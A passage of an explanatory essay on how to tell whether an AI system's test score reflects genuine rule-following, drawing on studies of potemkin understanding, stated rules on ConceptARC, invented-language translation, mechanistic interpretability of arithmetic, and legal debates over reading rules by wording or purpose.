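Asking a system to show its working is more useful when a question has only two possible answers, because a guess is right half the time. Barman and colleagues wrote 500 yes-or-no geometry questions and put the relevant rule in each prompt. One question asked whether certain points lie on a sphere, which they do if *x*² + *y*² + *z*² = 1 for each of them. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 62.0%. When the researchers also required sound working, OLMo-2-32B's score fell to 17.6%, while Qwen3-32B's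 hardly changed, at 61.6%. A bare "yes" counted as unsound, so OLMo-2-32B may have worked out some questions properly without getting credit. Even so, the results give much more reason to trust Qwen3-32B than OLMo-2-32B, despite their similar accuracy.

### Defining a haiku and recognising one

For people, a good definition can replace a great many test cases. If someone says that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables, a teacher will usually assume that he can tell which poems are haiku. The keystone framework of Mancoridis and colleagues explains why. The strings that an interpretation marks as valid or invalid include definitions as well as poems. Suppose that people interpret "haiku" in only three ways:

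- three lines of five, seven and five syllables;
- three lines of five, eight and five syllables;
- any poem of three lines.

Each of these people would give a different definition. Anyone who gives the first one must have the correct interpretation, *f\**, and will therefore classify every poem correctly, so the definition alone is a keystone.

Suppose that a language model gives the correct definition and then accepts a poem with eight syllables in the middle line. No interpretation on the list does both. The model's interpretation *f* agrees with *f\** on the keystone but differs elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. They call each string that the model gets wrong a potemkin. One such model is enough to show that models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, and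 that a correct answer on this keystone doesn't establish that a model understands the concept.

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example, or to edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They were wrong about 27.5% of the time when judging whether something was an example. The reported potemkin rate for that task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate, so that a model that guesses gets a rate of 1.

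That is still a lot of mistakes for a model that can recite the definition, but some of the tasks were hard for other reasons. A model might have to invent a game with nine possible outcomes and no repeated payoffs, in which a specified number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player can do better without another doing worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every one of its writing tasks in game theory but misjudged only 18% of the examples, so it may have been bad at constructing games to a specification. In psychology, the models had to find biases in posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I Overreacting", and the right answer was the majority view of a panel of three psychologists. A person who can define catastrophising might well disagree with the panel. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't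 measure how often people who can define these concepts misapply them.

They also tested whether models' answers were consistent. A model wrote an example or non-example of a concept, then judged it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, which suggests that it didn't simply hold a consistent misconception. For o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, the figure was 1.5%.

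A second automatic test gave a very different result for the same model. Each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded both its answers and versions in which it had deliberately put a mistake. o3-mini's grades differed from the expected ones in 33% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on potemkins, because a model that marks its own good answer as wrong has also misunderstood something. But the bound is less secure than it sounds. The instructions told the model to accept an answer only if the reasoning was completely correct, so a slip in arithmetic or overly strict grading could produce a disagreement without any confusion about the concept.

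For the restaurant, the larger problem is that most of this evidence tests the opposite inference. Mancoridis and colleagues test whether a system that defines a concept correctly also applies it correctly. The owner already has 970 correct verdicts and wants to know whether he can infer anything more from them. A system that could define a concept but not apply it would already have failed his test.

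One of their supplementary analyses comes closer to his question. They enlarged the keystone so that a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly, then tested it on ten more. Requiring more correct classifications improved performance on the further questions only modestly. If a model had to get all ten right, the test was hard to pass, since a model that is right 90% of the time would do so for only about 35% of concepts. The enlarged keystone also required only a handful of correct answers, far fewer than 970. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a held-out score predicts accuracy on more cases of the same kind, but they doubt that it predicts success at other tasks, such as explaining the notice to Derek or writing a better one.

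### Asking for the rule

Suppose the owner takes down his notice, shows the system some past visits with his verdicts, and asks it to judge a new visit and state the rule. The system judges the visit correctly and says the rule is "no animals that bark". This rule gives the right answer for nearly every dog, so a test might need a very large number of visits to show that it is wrong. Once the owner hears the rule, he can test it immediately with a basenji, a breed known for not barking.

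Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, tested models this way using ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles built around simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". The solver sees a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, infers the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers also asked models to state the rule, and at least two researchers had to agree on how to classify it. They counted a rule as intended if it captured the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them.

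In one puzzle, a shape lies on a patterned background. A human participant's rule was to take the shape. The rule OpenAI's o3 gave was to find the one colour missing from both the first row and the first column, and cut out the smallest rectangle containing it. This rule works for every example in the puzzle, but it would fail if the shape touched the top edge of the grid.

The table gives results for three models from the first half of 2025, as percentages of all the puzzles. The models could run Python code and used a medium amount of reasoning. In the first three rows, they received the grids as rows of numbers, one number for each colour. "Other rule" covers unintended and incorrect rules.

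| Model and format | Right grid, intended rule | Right grid, other rule | Wrong grid, intended rule | Wrong grid, other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, numbers | 54.8 | 20.8 | 2.3 | 22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, numbers | 44.4 | 10.7 | 13.5 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, numbers | 42.5 | 17.9 | 1.7 | 38.0 |
| o3, images | 20.2 | 8.9 | 18.8 | 52.1 |

When the grids were presented as numbers, o3 slightly outscored people, who got 73% of them right at their first attempt. But about 28% of o3's right answers, 19% of Claude's and 30% of Gemini's came with a rule that the designers hadn't intended or that didn't fit the examples. Some of these rules were shortcuts that only the number format made possible, such as relying on green having a larger number than red.

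Beger and colleagues report that only 8% of people's right answers came with a bad rule. The comparison with o3 is uncertain, because they had no usable rule for about another fifth of people's right answers. If all the missing rules had been bad, the human share would have been about 27%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but it shows why the researchers call the difference suggestive and ask for more work on it.

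The score could also make a model look worse than it was. When o3 received the puzzles as images and couldn't run code, it got 5.6% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for about 30% of the puzzles. Models often misjudged the size of the grid in the image, which would make the answer wrong even if the rule was right. Similarly, a restaurant system with a bad camera might let in a small dog that it took for a handbag, and it would need a better camera rather than another explanation of the notice.

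There are two reasons to be careful with stated rules. First, the stated rule may not be the one the model used, as in Qwen3-32B's addition records. Beger and colleagues can't exclude this, although they found that the stated rules and the grids generally agreed when the puzzles were given as numbers. Second, the "intended" rule is the one the designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits the examples just as well, and Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes the designers' rule the right one.

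The second worry matters less in practice, because different rules usually give different answers in some cases. In one puzzle, o3's rule depended on whether the grid contained a blue cell. The rule gave the right answer on the test grid but would have been wrong on other grids the designers had made for the same puzzle. A stated rule is useful to an examiner even if she doesn't trust it, because she can use it to choose which cases to try next. If the system's stated rule is "no animals that bark" but it turns the basenji away, she learns that it wasn't using that rule.

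Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared how well newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, act on a rule with how well they state it. Their benchmark, Hero's Journey, is a text adventure in which a warrior must defeat a guardian. The model reads accounts of earlier quests and has to work out, for example, that the guardian's class determines the size of the weapon needed and the guardian's role determines its colour. It then has to buy the right weapon, travel to the castle and fight. A player can eventually win by trying every possibility, so the score rewards winning in few attempts.

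Earlier tests of this sort often left several rules compatible with the examples, so a model could fail merely by picking a different one. Zheng and colleagues chose accounts that together contain enough information to recover the hidden rule. For example, if a ranger who is a prophet needs a large red weapon, and a captain who is a surgeon needs a short purple one, a reader can't tell whether the class or the role determines the size. An account of a ranger who is a surgeon would help to show which does.

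On average, people beat the strongest model by 13% on acting and by 30% on stating the rule, although the strongest models came close to people at acting in some tasks. Only seven people took part, and the two named models are the lighter versions in their families, so the exact gaps may not mean much. But the larger gap in stating the rule fits what Beger and colleagues found. A test that counts only successful actions can make a model look more like a person than a test that also requires it to explain what it was doing.

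### Rules that no training text contains

A system that had never read the notice could still judge Joe and Steve correctly by relying on ordinary manners. The owner could prevent this by putting up a notice that no restaurant has, such as "Guests Without Dogs Not Permitted". Now Joe is welcome and Steve has to leave. A system that relied on what usually happens in restaurants would get both wrong, so one that got both right would have to be using the notice.

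Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues took this idea much further in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a preprint from September. "Stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, and people now often use it for the claim that language models only reproduce statistical patterns in text. Zimmerman and colleagues tested a strong version of this claim, that surface-level patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur together, are enough to explain everything a model does. They described invented languages to the models in plain English, without examples of correct output, and designed the rules so that familiar patterns would often lead to the wrong answer.

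The study used GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3 (with thinking mode on and off), and collected 50 outputs per rule from each. Llama-3 was a base model, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. These were not the leading models of September 2026, but that matters less when the aim is to show that something is possible.

One experiment used pairs of letters that rarely occur together in English. If a model merely repeats what it has just read, mentioning the pairs in the prompt should be enough to make it use them. The researchers asked for an ordinary story, then for an ordinary story after a prompt that listed the rare pairs, and then for a story in a new language built out of those pairs. In GPT-4o's stories, the rare pairs made up a median of 0%, 0.2% and 56.6% of all letter pairs, respectively, so merely mentioning them had almost no effect. Llama-3 was the exception, since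 its use of the pairs did not differ reliably between the last two prompts.

In another experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb and give it the ending "-qw". Words that occur together in English are usually related, so this goes against a strong habit. When the instructions also said that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose verbs less similar to the main ones. They also marked fewer of the verbs correctly, so following one part of the instructions better may have made them follow another part worse.

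The translation tasks are the best evidence because they have answer keys. In the easier one, the model translates between two invented systems that use the same three endings differently. "-qw" means the past in the first system and the future in the second, while "-jx" means the present in the first and the past in the second. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. The model has to satisfy about 15 such requirements at once, covering vocabulary, word order and family relationships. Every model's output was closer to the key than random strings were, and Qwen3 in thinking mode sometimes matched the key exactly.

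It is hard to see how a model could do that by reproducing familiar sequences of words. The languages could in principle have been in its training data, but Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They couldn't search GPT-4o's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published, but it seems unlikely that anyone had written down these languages before.

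The harder translation task has about 17 requirements, only slightly more than the easier one, but its answer consists mostly of numbers and punctuation and shares no characters with the prompt. On a measure of overlap with the answer key that runs from 0 to 1, Qwen3 in thinking mode had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama-3 had 0. If a model handled the requirements independently of the symbols, changing the symbols should have made less difference. People also find familiar puzzles harder in unfamiliar notation, but GPT-4o's near-total failure suggests that its success on the easier task depended on familiar forms.

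Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that statistical learning can produce some abstraction based on meaning, but not that models understand as people do. This conclusion is reasonable and enough to rule out the crudest explanation of the restaurant system's score, that such a system could only ever match words. A system could still use subtler shortcuts, such as responding to the content of "Guests Without Dogs Not Permitted" but treating every animal in a description as a dog.

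An existence proof also has a different standard from the owner's. He needs to know how often his system will be right, so one impressive verdict among many bad ones is no use to him. But even a few exact translations into an invented language are evidence of what guides the model, because they are so hard to produce by accident, whereas 950 correct verdicts on ordinary guests could come from a program that looks for the word "dog". Zimmerman and colleagues don't try to identify the abstractions their best model used, and its translations alone would probably not be enough to do so.

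## What the inside of a model adds to its score

So far, the examiner has seen only the restaurant system's inputs and outputs. The system's developers can also study the computation in between. That computation bears directly on the fourth step of the argument, from applying a rule correctly to being guided by it. A program that searches for the word "dog" and a system that works out which animals are present may give the same answers on a thousand visits, but their internal computations must differ.

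### Reading a network and changing it

A language model is a neural network. It turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. Each layer contains many units called neurons, and a neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input. Developers can record every activation, but the record is just a long list of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers do.

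Researchers can start by training a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact from the model's activations. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network was trained only on lists of moves, without being given the board or the rules. A probe could still predict what was on each square from the network's activations, with an error rate as low as about 2%.

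As Freeborn points out, a probe shows that information is present in a network but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the network's activations and see whether its answer changes. Li and colleagues changed them until the probe indicated a different board position. The network then predicted moves that were legal in the new position, even when no real game could have led to it.

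Activation patching replaces a model's activations on one input with its activations on another. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) recorded a language model's activations on "21 + 17 =", then gave it "226 − 68 =". They replaced one component's activation on the second problem with the one recorded from the first, and measured how much the probability of 158 fell and the probability of 38 rose. In an ablation, researchers instead set an activation to zero or to its average, which removes the information it carried about the particular input.

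The restaurant's developers could patch activations between two descriptions of a visit that differ only in the animal. If copying the activations for a monkey into the description with a terrier changes the verdict from "broken" to "not broken", the verdict depends on something in those activations. The developers would need further swaps, with a poodle and a hot dog, to find out whether the verdict depends on the kind of animal or on something that usually goes with it.

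### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used these methods to explain almost everything a small network did. They had trained it to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 110 + 5 gives 2. Each number runs from 0 to 112, which gives 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the pairs and held out the rest.

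The network adds by rotating around a circle, much as people do when they work out that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. It uses several circles at once, each with a different frequency *k*, which is the number of times that counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle. Adding 1 rotates by the angle *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network works in three steps.

1. It represents the inputs *a* and *b* as points on the circle, with coordinates cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*) and cos(*wb*), sin(*wb*).
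2. It combines them into the point for *a* + *b*, using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) and adds up the scores from all the circles.

If *c* is correct, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, its maximum. With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as well. The network relied on five circles, and the table shows how the wrong answer 10 to the sum 110 + 5 scores if all five count equally.

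| Answer to 110 + 5 | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 (wrong) | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its performance much worse, while removing everything else improved it slightly. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with formulas made of sines and cosines, and accuracy didn't change.

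The network had learned its training pairs quickly, but its held-out accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the circular method. Removing the five frequencies hurt its performance on the training pairs more and more, but its performance on the held-out pairs hardly changed. Held-out accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers had interfered with the general method.

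Weight decay, which keeps pushing parameters towards smaller values during training, made the memorised answers fade. The circular method needs smaller parameters than memorising the pairs does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, held-out accuracy never rose sharply.

A model can therefore have an almost complete mechanism and still get a low held-out score. Knowing the mechanism adds much less to the finished network's high score, because the training and held-out pairs together cover every case of the rule. The owner's notice covers an unlimited number of visits, so knowing the mechanism of a system that applies the notice could add much more.

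### Two mechanisms for one rule

Networks can learn this kind of addition in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Some used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, and others used a different method, the Pizza.

A Pizza network also places *a* and *b* on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. The halfway points for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by finding the right line. The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both halfway points are at the centre, although the sums are different. The network therefore uses several circles, since numbers opposite each other on one may be close together on another.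 When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of its sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

Small changes to a network's design or starting values could switch it from one method to the other. How different the methods are may depend on how abstractly one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that the various circuits researchers have found all implement a single abstract algorithm.

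These results weaken the claim that a system guided by a rule must have one particular mechanism. Both methods compute the answer from the two numbers and the relation between them, but neither works as a child would, by adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if necessary. The Pizza is slightly odder, because how strongly it favors the right answer also depends on *a* − *b*, which is irrelevant to the rule. But if the answer is always right, this seems no worse than a waiter being more confident about large dogs than small ones.

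### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models that had learned arithmetic from ordinary text, and they didn't find one single procedure like the Clock. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the right answers for a given operation. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron was active because the result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of all the answers in that range. Other neurons responded to patterns such as the first number being even. Each raised the right answer's score a little, and together they usually made it the highest.

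The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic method matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one recognisable pattern. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons for several of the patterns that a problem fitted.

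Unlike searching for "dog", each of these heuristics reflects a true fact about arithmetic, and a few of them together can identify the answer. For example, a number between 150 and 159 that ends in 8 must be 158. The five circles in the network that adds modulo 113 also combine partial clues, but they fit together for every pair of numbers. Nothing guarantees that the heuristics will. Some neurons failed to respond to problems that fitted their pattern. When Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 wrong answers with 50 right ones, the wrong ones had no shortage of relevant neurons, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. An examiner who knew only the rule would find it hard to predict where such failures would occur.

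The study used only numbers that the model reads as single units, which in Llama3-8B means numbers up to about 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reads one digit at a time might use a method closer to the one children learn at school.

Later work mostly extends these findings. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita gave three Llama models the same calculations written as bare symbols, Python code and word problems. They found a core of heuristic neurons that all three formats shared, and these neurons tended to respond to the same types of pattern in each. That counts against the idea that the models learned arithmetic separately for each format.

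Naganna and colleagues then looked at calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected most of the errors, including more than 97% for addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same neurons, not from separate mechanisms. That may be right, but the copying experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the copied activations came from layers where a probe could already read the answer. The failed attempt may therefore have received the answer from the successful one.

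Two other papers suggest that the mechanism may vary with the task. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the idea of heuristics to comparing quantities, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about concepts that repeat in a cycle. Arithmetic itself also has rival explanations. Naganna and colleagues mention one in which a model estimates the rough size of the answer in one pathway and works out the finer detail in another.

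### A model that had never seen the database

Researchers have also tried to turn this kind of inspection into a scored test. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained two small models to translate English requests into database queries. A request might ask for the "url" from the "safekeeping copy" when the database has a table named "backup" with a column named "website". The correct query uses the database's own names, so a model is supposed to look them up in the schema, which describes the database. Only one of the models saw the schema during training.

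The second model, still without the schema, got 93.5% of the table and column names right on held-out requests. It could do this only by learning which names usually go with which English words. A restaurant system could similarly rely on ordinary manners instead of the notice.

Habibi and colleagues then gave each model 100 pairs of prompts in which one word of the schema differed. To pass, a model had to meet three conditions:

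- changing the word changed which answer the model preferred, by at least a set amount;
- restoring the original activations for that word, in a single layer, undid at least 90% of the change;
- the layer that worked most often across the whole set was among those that worked for this pair.

The model trained with the schema passed the checks on 76 pairs, and the other model passed on 59. Their scores for names differed by less than 6 points, so Habibi and colleagues conclude that the checks detect a failure that accuracy does not show.

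The evidence for this is mixed. A stricter measure of accuracy, the share of queries that were correct in full, had already separated the models. The one trained with the schema scored 94.0% and the other 72.1%, a wider gap than on the mechanistic checks. Another problem is that the second model passed 59 checks out of 100 although it had never learned to use a schema. The first condition tests only whether the schema affects the model's preference, and unfamiliar text can do that by confusing the model. When this model received the schema, its share of fully correct queries fell from 72.1% to 10.4%.

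The study is therefore a good example of high accuracy without the intended method, but it doesn't show that discovering this required inspecting the mechanism. A simpler test would be to rename the columns and see whether the model's queries changed to match. The mechanistic checks could still help locate where in the network a failure arises. Habibi and colleagues accept that their thresholds need better calibration and that patching can put a network into states it wouldn't normally reach.

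### One pattern or a patchwork

Mechanism is central to Freeborn's definition of understanding. Under this definition, a system understands a property of a subject to the extent that it meets four conditions. Part of the system must work as an adequate model of the subject. This model must track the property without memorising it. Stable links must connect the model to the subject, such as a fixed way of turning a visit into words and an output into a verdict. The system itself must be able to use the model to derive approximately correct answers.

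On this account, tracking a property means capturing a real pattern, an idea Freeborn takes from Dennett. A pattern is real if it has a description that is shorter than a list of all the data and supports reliable predictions. "Visits with dogs break the rule" is much shorter than a list of every visit with its verdict, and it also covers visits that nobody has recorded. A shortcut is brief too, so the model's predictions must also hold when irrelevant features change, such as the guest's coat or lunch order.

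Freeborn trained his own network to add modulo 113, using 60% of the pairs, and saw the same late jump in held-out accuracy. The network's scores for the possible answers depended on a small set of frequencies, as they would if it was using the sum of the two numbers. He concludes that the network was "correct for the right kind of reason".

He doesn't think most networks are so tidy. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that neural networks with many layers often do understand things, but in pieces. They capture real regularities that hold in some regions and fail in others, without uniting them under a few general principles. He cites the bag of heuristics as a possible example. Training tends to produce such patchworks because a flexible network can fit its data in many ways, and local improvements often lead to a patchwork first. Once the patchwork makes few errors, little in the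 training pushes the network to replace it. The modular addition network did replace its memorised answers, but weight decay pushed it to do so and a simple rule was available.

The distinction affects how much we can conclude from a held-out score. Freeborn borrows a term from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if it joins unrelated claims, so that evidence for one part lends no support to the others. The restaurant system could score 970 whether it uses the same internal representation of dogs for every visit or learned separate responses to terriers, spaniels and guide dogs. In the first case, its success with terriers is evidence about how it will treat guide dogs, but in the second, 900 correct verdicts on terriers provide very little evidence about Derek.

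Freeborn presents his definition as a starting point for the debate, not as an analysis of the ordinary meaning of "understanding". It doesn't require consciousness or language. He leaves applying it to language models for later work, which he expects to involve asking whether they understand language and whether that gives them an understanding of the world.

### Is mechanism part of understanding or evidence of it?

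Someone who holds a performance-based account can accept all these findings and still deny that understanding requires a particular mechanism. On this view, researchers look inside a system to predict its answers to untested questions, just as engineers inspect a bridge's girders to predict how it will behave under untested loads. Once researchers have checked all 12,769 sums modulo 113, learning about the circles adds nothing to what they know about which sums the network can do.

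Freeborn would disagree, because a stored list of all 12,769 answers would pass the same check without capturing any pattern. The list is a small version of Block's lookup table, and readers will probably judge the two alike. We can use interpretability to find out whether a system stores answers or captures a pattern, but not whether that difference matters to understanding.

For rules with an unlimited range, the disagreement has less practical effect, because both sides want evidence about untested cases and a mechanism can provide it. However, researchers identify the mechanism from samples too. Nikankin and colleagues located the important components with 100 problems per operation and checked them with another 100, all of which the model had answered correctly. By their measure, these components accounted for 96% of the model's performance. The mechanism found in a restaurant system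 might account for 96% of its performance on ordinary visits but leave out the part that misjudges guide dogs, so researchers would still need to test the system on cases with guide dogs.

Nobody knows which mechanism human understanding requires, and it would be unfair to fail a language model for using a bag of heuristics if people use one too. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56, add 99 by adding 100 and subtracting 1, and need paper for long calculations. Freeborn suspects that much human understanding is piecemeal. A physicist catching a ball doesn't solve Newton's equations, and chess grandmasters rely heavily on recognising patterns. An experienced waiter may spot dogs from a mixture of leads, barking and muddy paws, and we trust him to watch the door without first checking what his neurons are doing.

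A more modest requirement doesn't compare the system with people. If a rule guides a system, the system's mechanism should respond to the features that determine how the rule applies and ignore the others, in every kind of case the rule covers. In Boghossian's terms, meeting this requirement would show that a built-in rule explains the system's answers, but not that the rule is its reason for giving them.

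The requirement also assumes that people agree on which features matter to the rule. They agree about addition, and Habibi and colleagues limit their proposal to tasks with a well-defined intended algorithm. In Derek's case, a patching experiment might show whether the system's verdict depends on his dog's species or its behaviour, but lawyers could still disagree about which it should depend on.

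## Legal interpretation: wording, purpose and hard cases

An examiner who tests addition can look up the answers. In the restaurant, the owner has supplied them, sometimes going by his wording and sometimes by his purpose. But suppose that a waiter turns Derek away and Derek sues. A judge would have to interpret the notice for herself, and lawyers disagree about how she should do it. (In many countries, disability law would let Derek in whatever the notice said. The question here is only whether he broke the owner's rule.)

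### Vehicles in the park

In a 1958 article, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear whether it forbids a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases around it. A judge can apply the rule to core cases without asking whether the result is good, but in the penumbra the word's meaning doesn't settle the matter, so she has to decide partly by considering what the rule ought to achieve.

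On Hart's 1958 account, Derek broke the rule and Bill did not, because a guide dog is clearly a dog and a monkey clearly isn't. Neither case is in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether the rule's wording applies. Guests with a wolf hybrid or a robot dog would be harder cases for Hart.

Lon Fuller replied in the same journal that a rule's purpose matters even in its core cases. He asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is not clear that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller thought ordinary cars seem an easy case only because everyone already has a rough idea of what such a rule is for.

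Another of Fuller's examples is more like the restaurant case. A rule makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. At three in the morning, a passenger whose train is late is sitting upright on a bench, snoring. Another man has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Fuller asked which of them a judge should fine. The man with the pillow is in Bill's position, and the passenger is in Derek's, since he has done what the rule's wording forbids without causing the trouble it was meant to prevent.

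On this approach, Derek did not break the rule. Bill's case is less certain. A judge who may fine the man with the pillow can presumably find against Bill too, but lawyers who will read an exception into a rule are often reluctant to punish people for something the rule doesn't mention. Hart later moved some way towards Fuller. In the introduction to his collected essays, published in 1983, he accepted that the obvious purpose of a legal rule can show that its words don't have their usual meaning there.

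Frederick Schauer, in his 1991 book *Playing by the Rules*, used a restaurant's ban on dogs as an example. The owner bans dogs because they often cause the trouble he wants to avoid. The rule covers too much, because some dogs, like Derek's, cause no trouble. It also covers too little, because some other animals, like Bill's monkey, cause plenty.

Schauer thought that any real rule has these faults. If a waiter ignored the wording whenever it failed to serve the purpose, he would in effect be applying the rule "no nuisances", and the notice about dogs would just be a rule of thumb. Sticking to the wording produces some bad results, but guests can predict what will happen to them, and the owner needn't trust every waiter's judgment. Schauer also allowed that a strong enough reason can override a rule, so he could say that Derek broke the rule and that the waiter should let him in anyway. A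 system that can only answer "broken" or "not broken" can't express the second of those judgments.

### Three answer keys for the same visits

An examiner could draw at least three answer keys from these theories. Under both Hart's 1958 account and Schauer's, the key follows the wording, so Derek broke the rule and Bill didn't. Reading the rule entirely by its purpose reverses both answers. A judge who lets purpose excuse people but never condemn them would say neither man broke the rule.

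Suppose the thousand test visits include 25 guests with guide dogs and 25 with monkeys, and that each of three systems follows one of these approaches perfectly.

| How the system decides | Marked by wording | Marked by purpose | Marked by wording with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| By wording | 1,000 | 950 | 975 |
| By purpose | 950 | 1,000 | 975 |
| By wording with exceptions | 975 | 975 | 1,000 |

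Each of the three systems applies its own theory of interpretation without error and loses marks only when the examiner holds a different one. The gaps between their scores are small only because divergent visits are rare in this test. On the 50 divergent visits alone, the first two systems would each score 0% if graded by the other's answer key.

The original system got 970 answers right by the owner's wording. If an examiner marks the same answers by purpose, its score could be anything from 920 to 980, depending on where its 30 errors were. The score is 920 if all the errors were on ordinary visits, because the 50 divergent answers also become wrong. It is 980 if they were all on divergent visits, because those 30 answers become correct and the other 20 divergent answers become wrong.

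### Asking people for the answers

When experts disagree about the correct answers, a researcher can ask ordinary people to judge the cases and compare a model's answers with theirs. Nunes and colleagues did this with four rules, about dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes in an apartment and shooting wild animals. Each rule came with four stories like those of Joe, Derek, Bill and Steve. The ban on shoes, for example, was meant to keep the floor clean, so wearing brand-new shoes violates only its wording, while walking in with dirty bare feet violates only its purpose.

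In the first experiment, 115 people rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person in each story had broken the rule. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B did the same in 240 separate runs each. Some participants and runs got stories that had been online for years, and others got new ones that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended. In the new restaurant stories, Vicky brings a noisy dog, Louis brings a well-behaved service dog, Paula brings a squawking parrot, and Josh just has lunch with a friend.

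Wording and purpose each affected the ratings from people and from all four models, in both sets of stories. No model's ratings depended only on whether there was a dog or only on whether there was a nuisance.

People gave slightly less weight to wording in the new stories than in the old ones, although the researchers had matched the two sets carefully and registered a prediction that people would treat them alike. Breaking the wording raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old set and 2.78 in the new one. All four models shifted in the same direction, and by more. Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models responded to a difference between the sets that was too subtle for the researchers to notice when they wrote them.

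This is good evidence against a system that merely repeats published verdicts, because no verdicts on Louis or Paula had been published. It is weaker evidence against the shallower kind of generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues found when they trained a model on reworded test items. Louis's case closely matches Derek's, with a different name and nearly the same dog. A model that had stored a verdict on Derek could therefore judge Louis by resemblance, although this would make it harder to explain why the model's answers shifted as people's did. The shift in people's answers was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.036), so the finding needs to be replicated with new participants.

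### How high is a correlation of 0.91?

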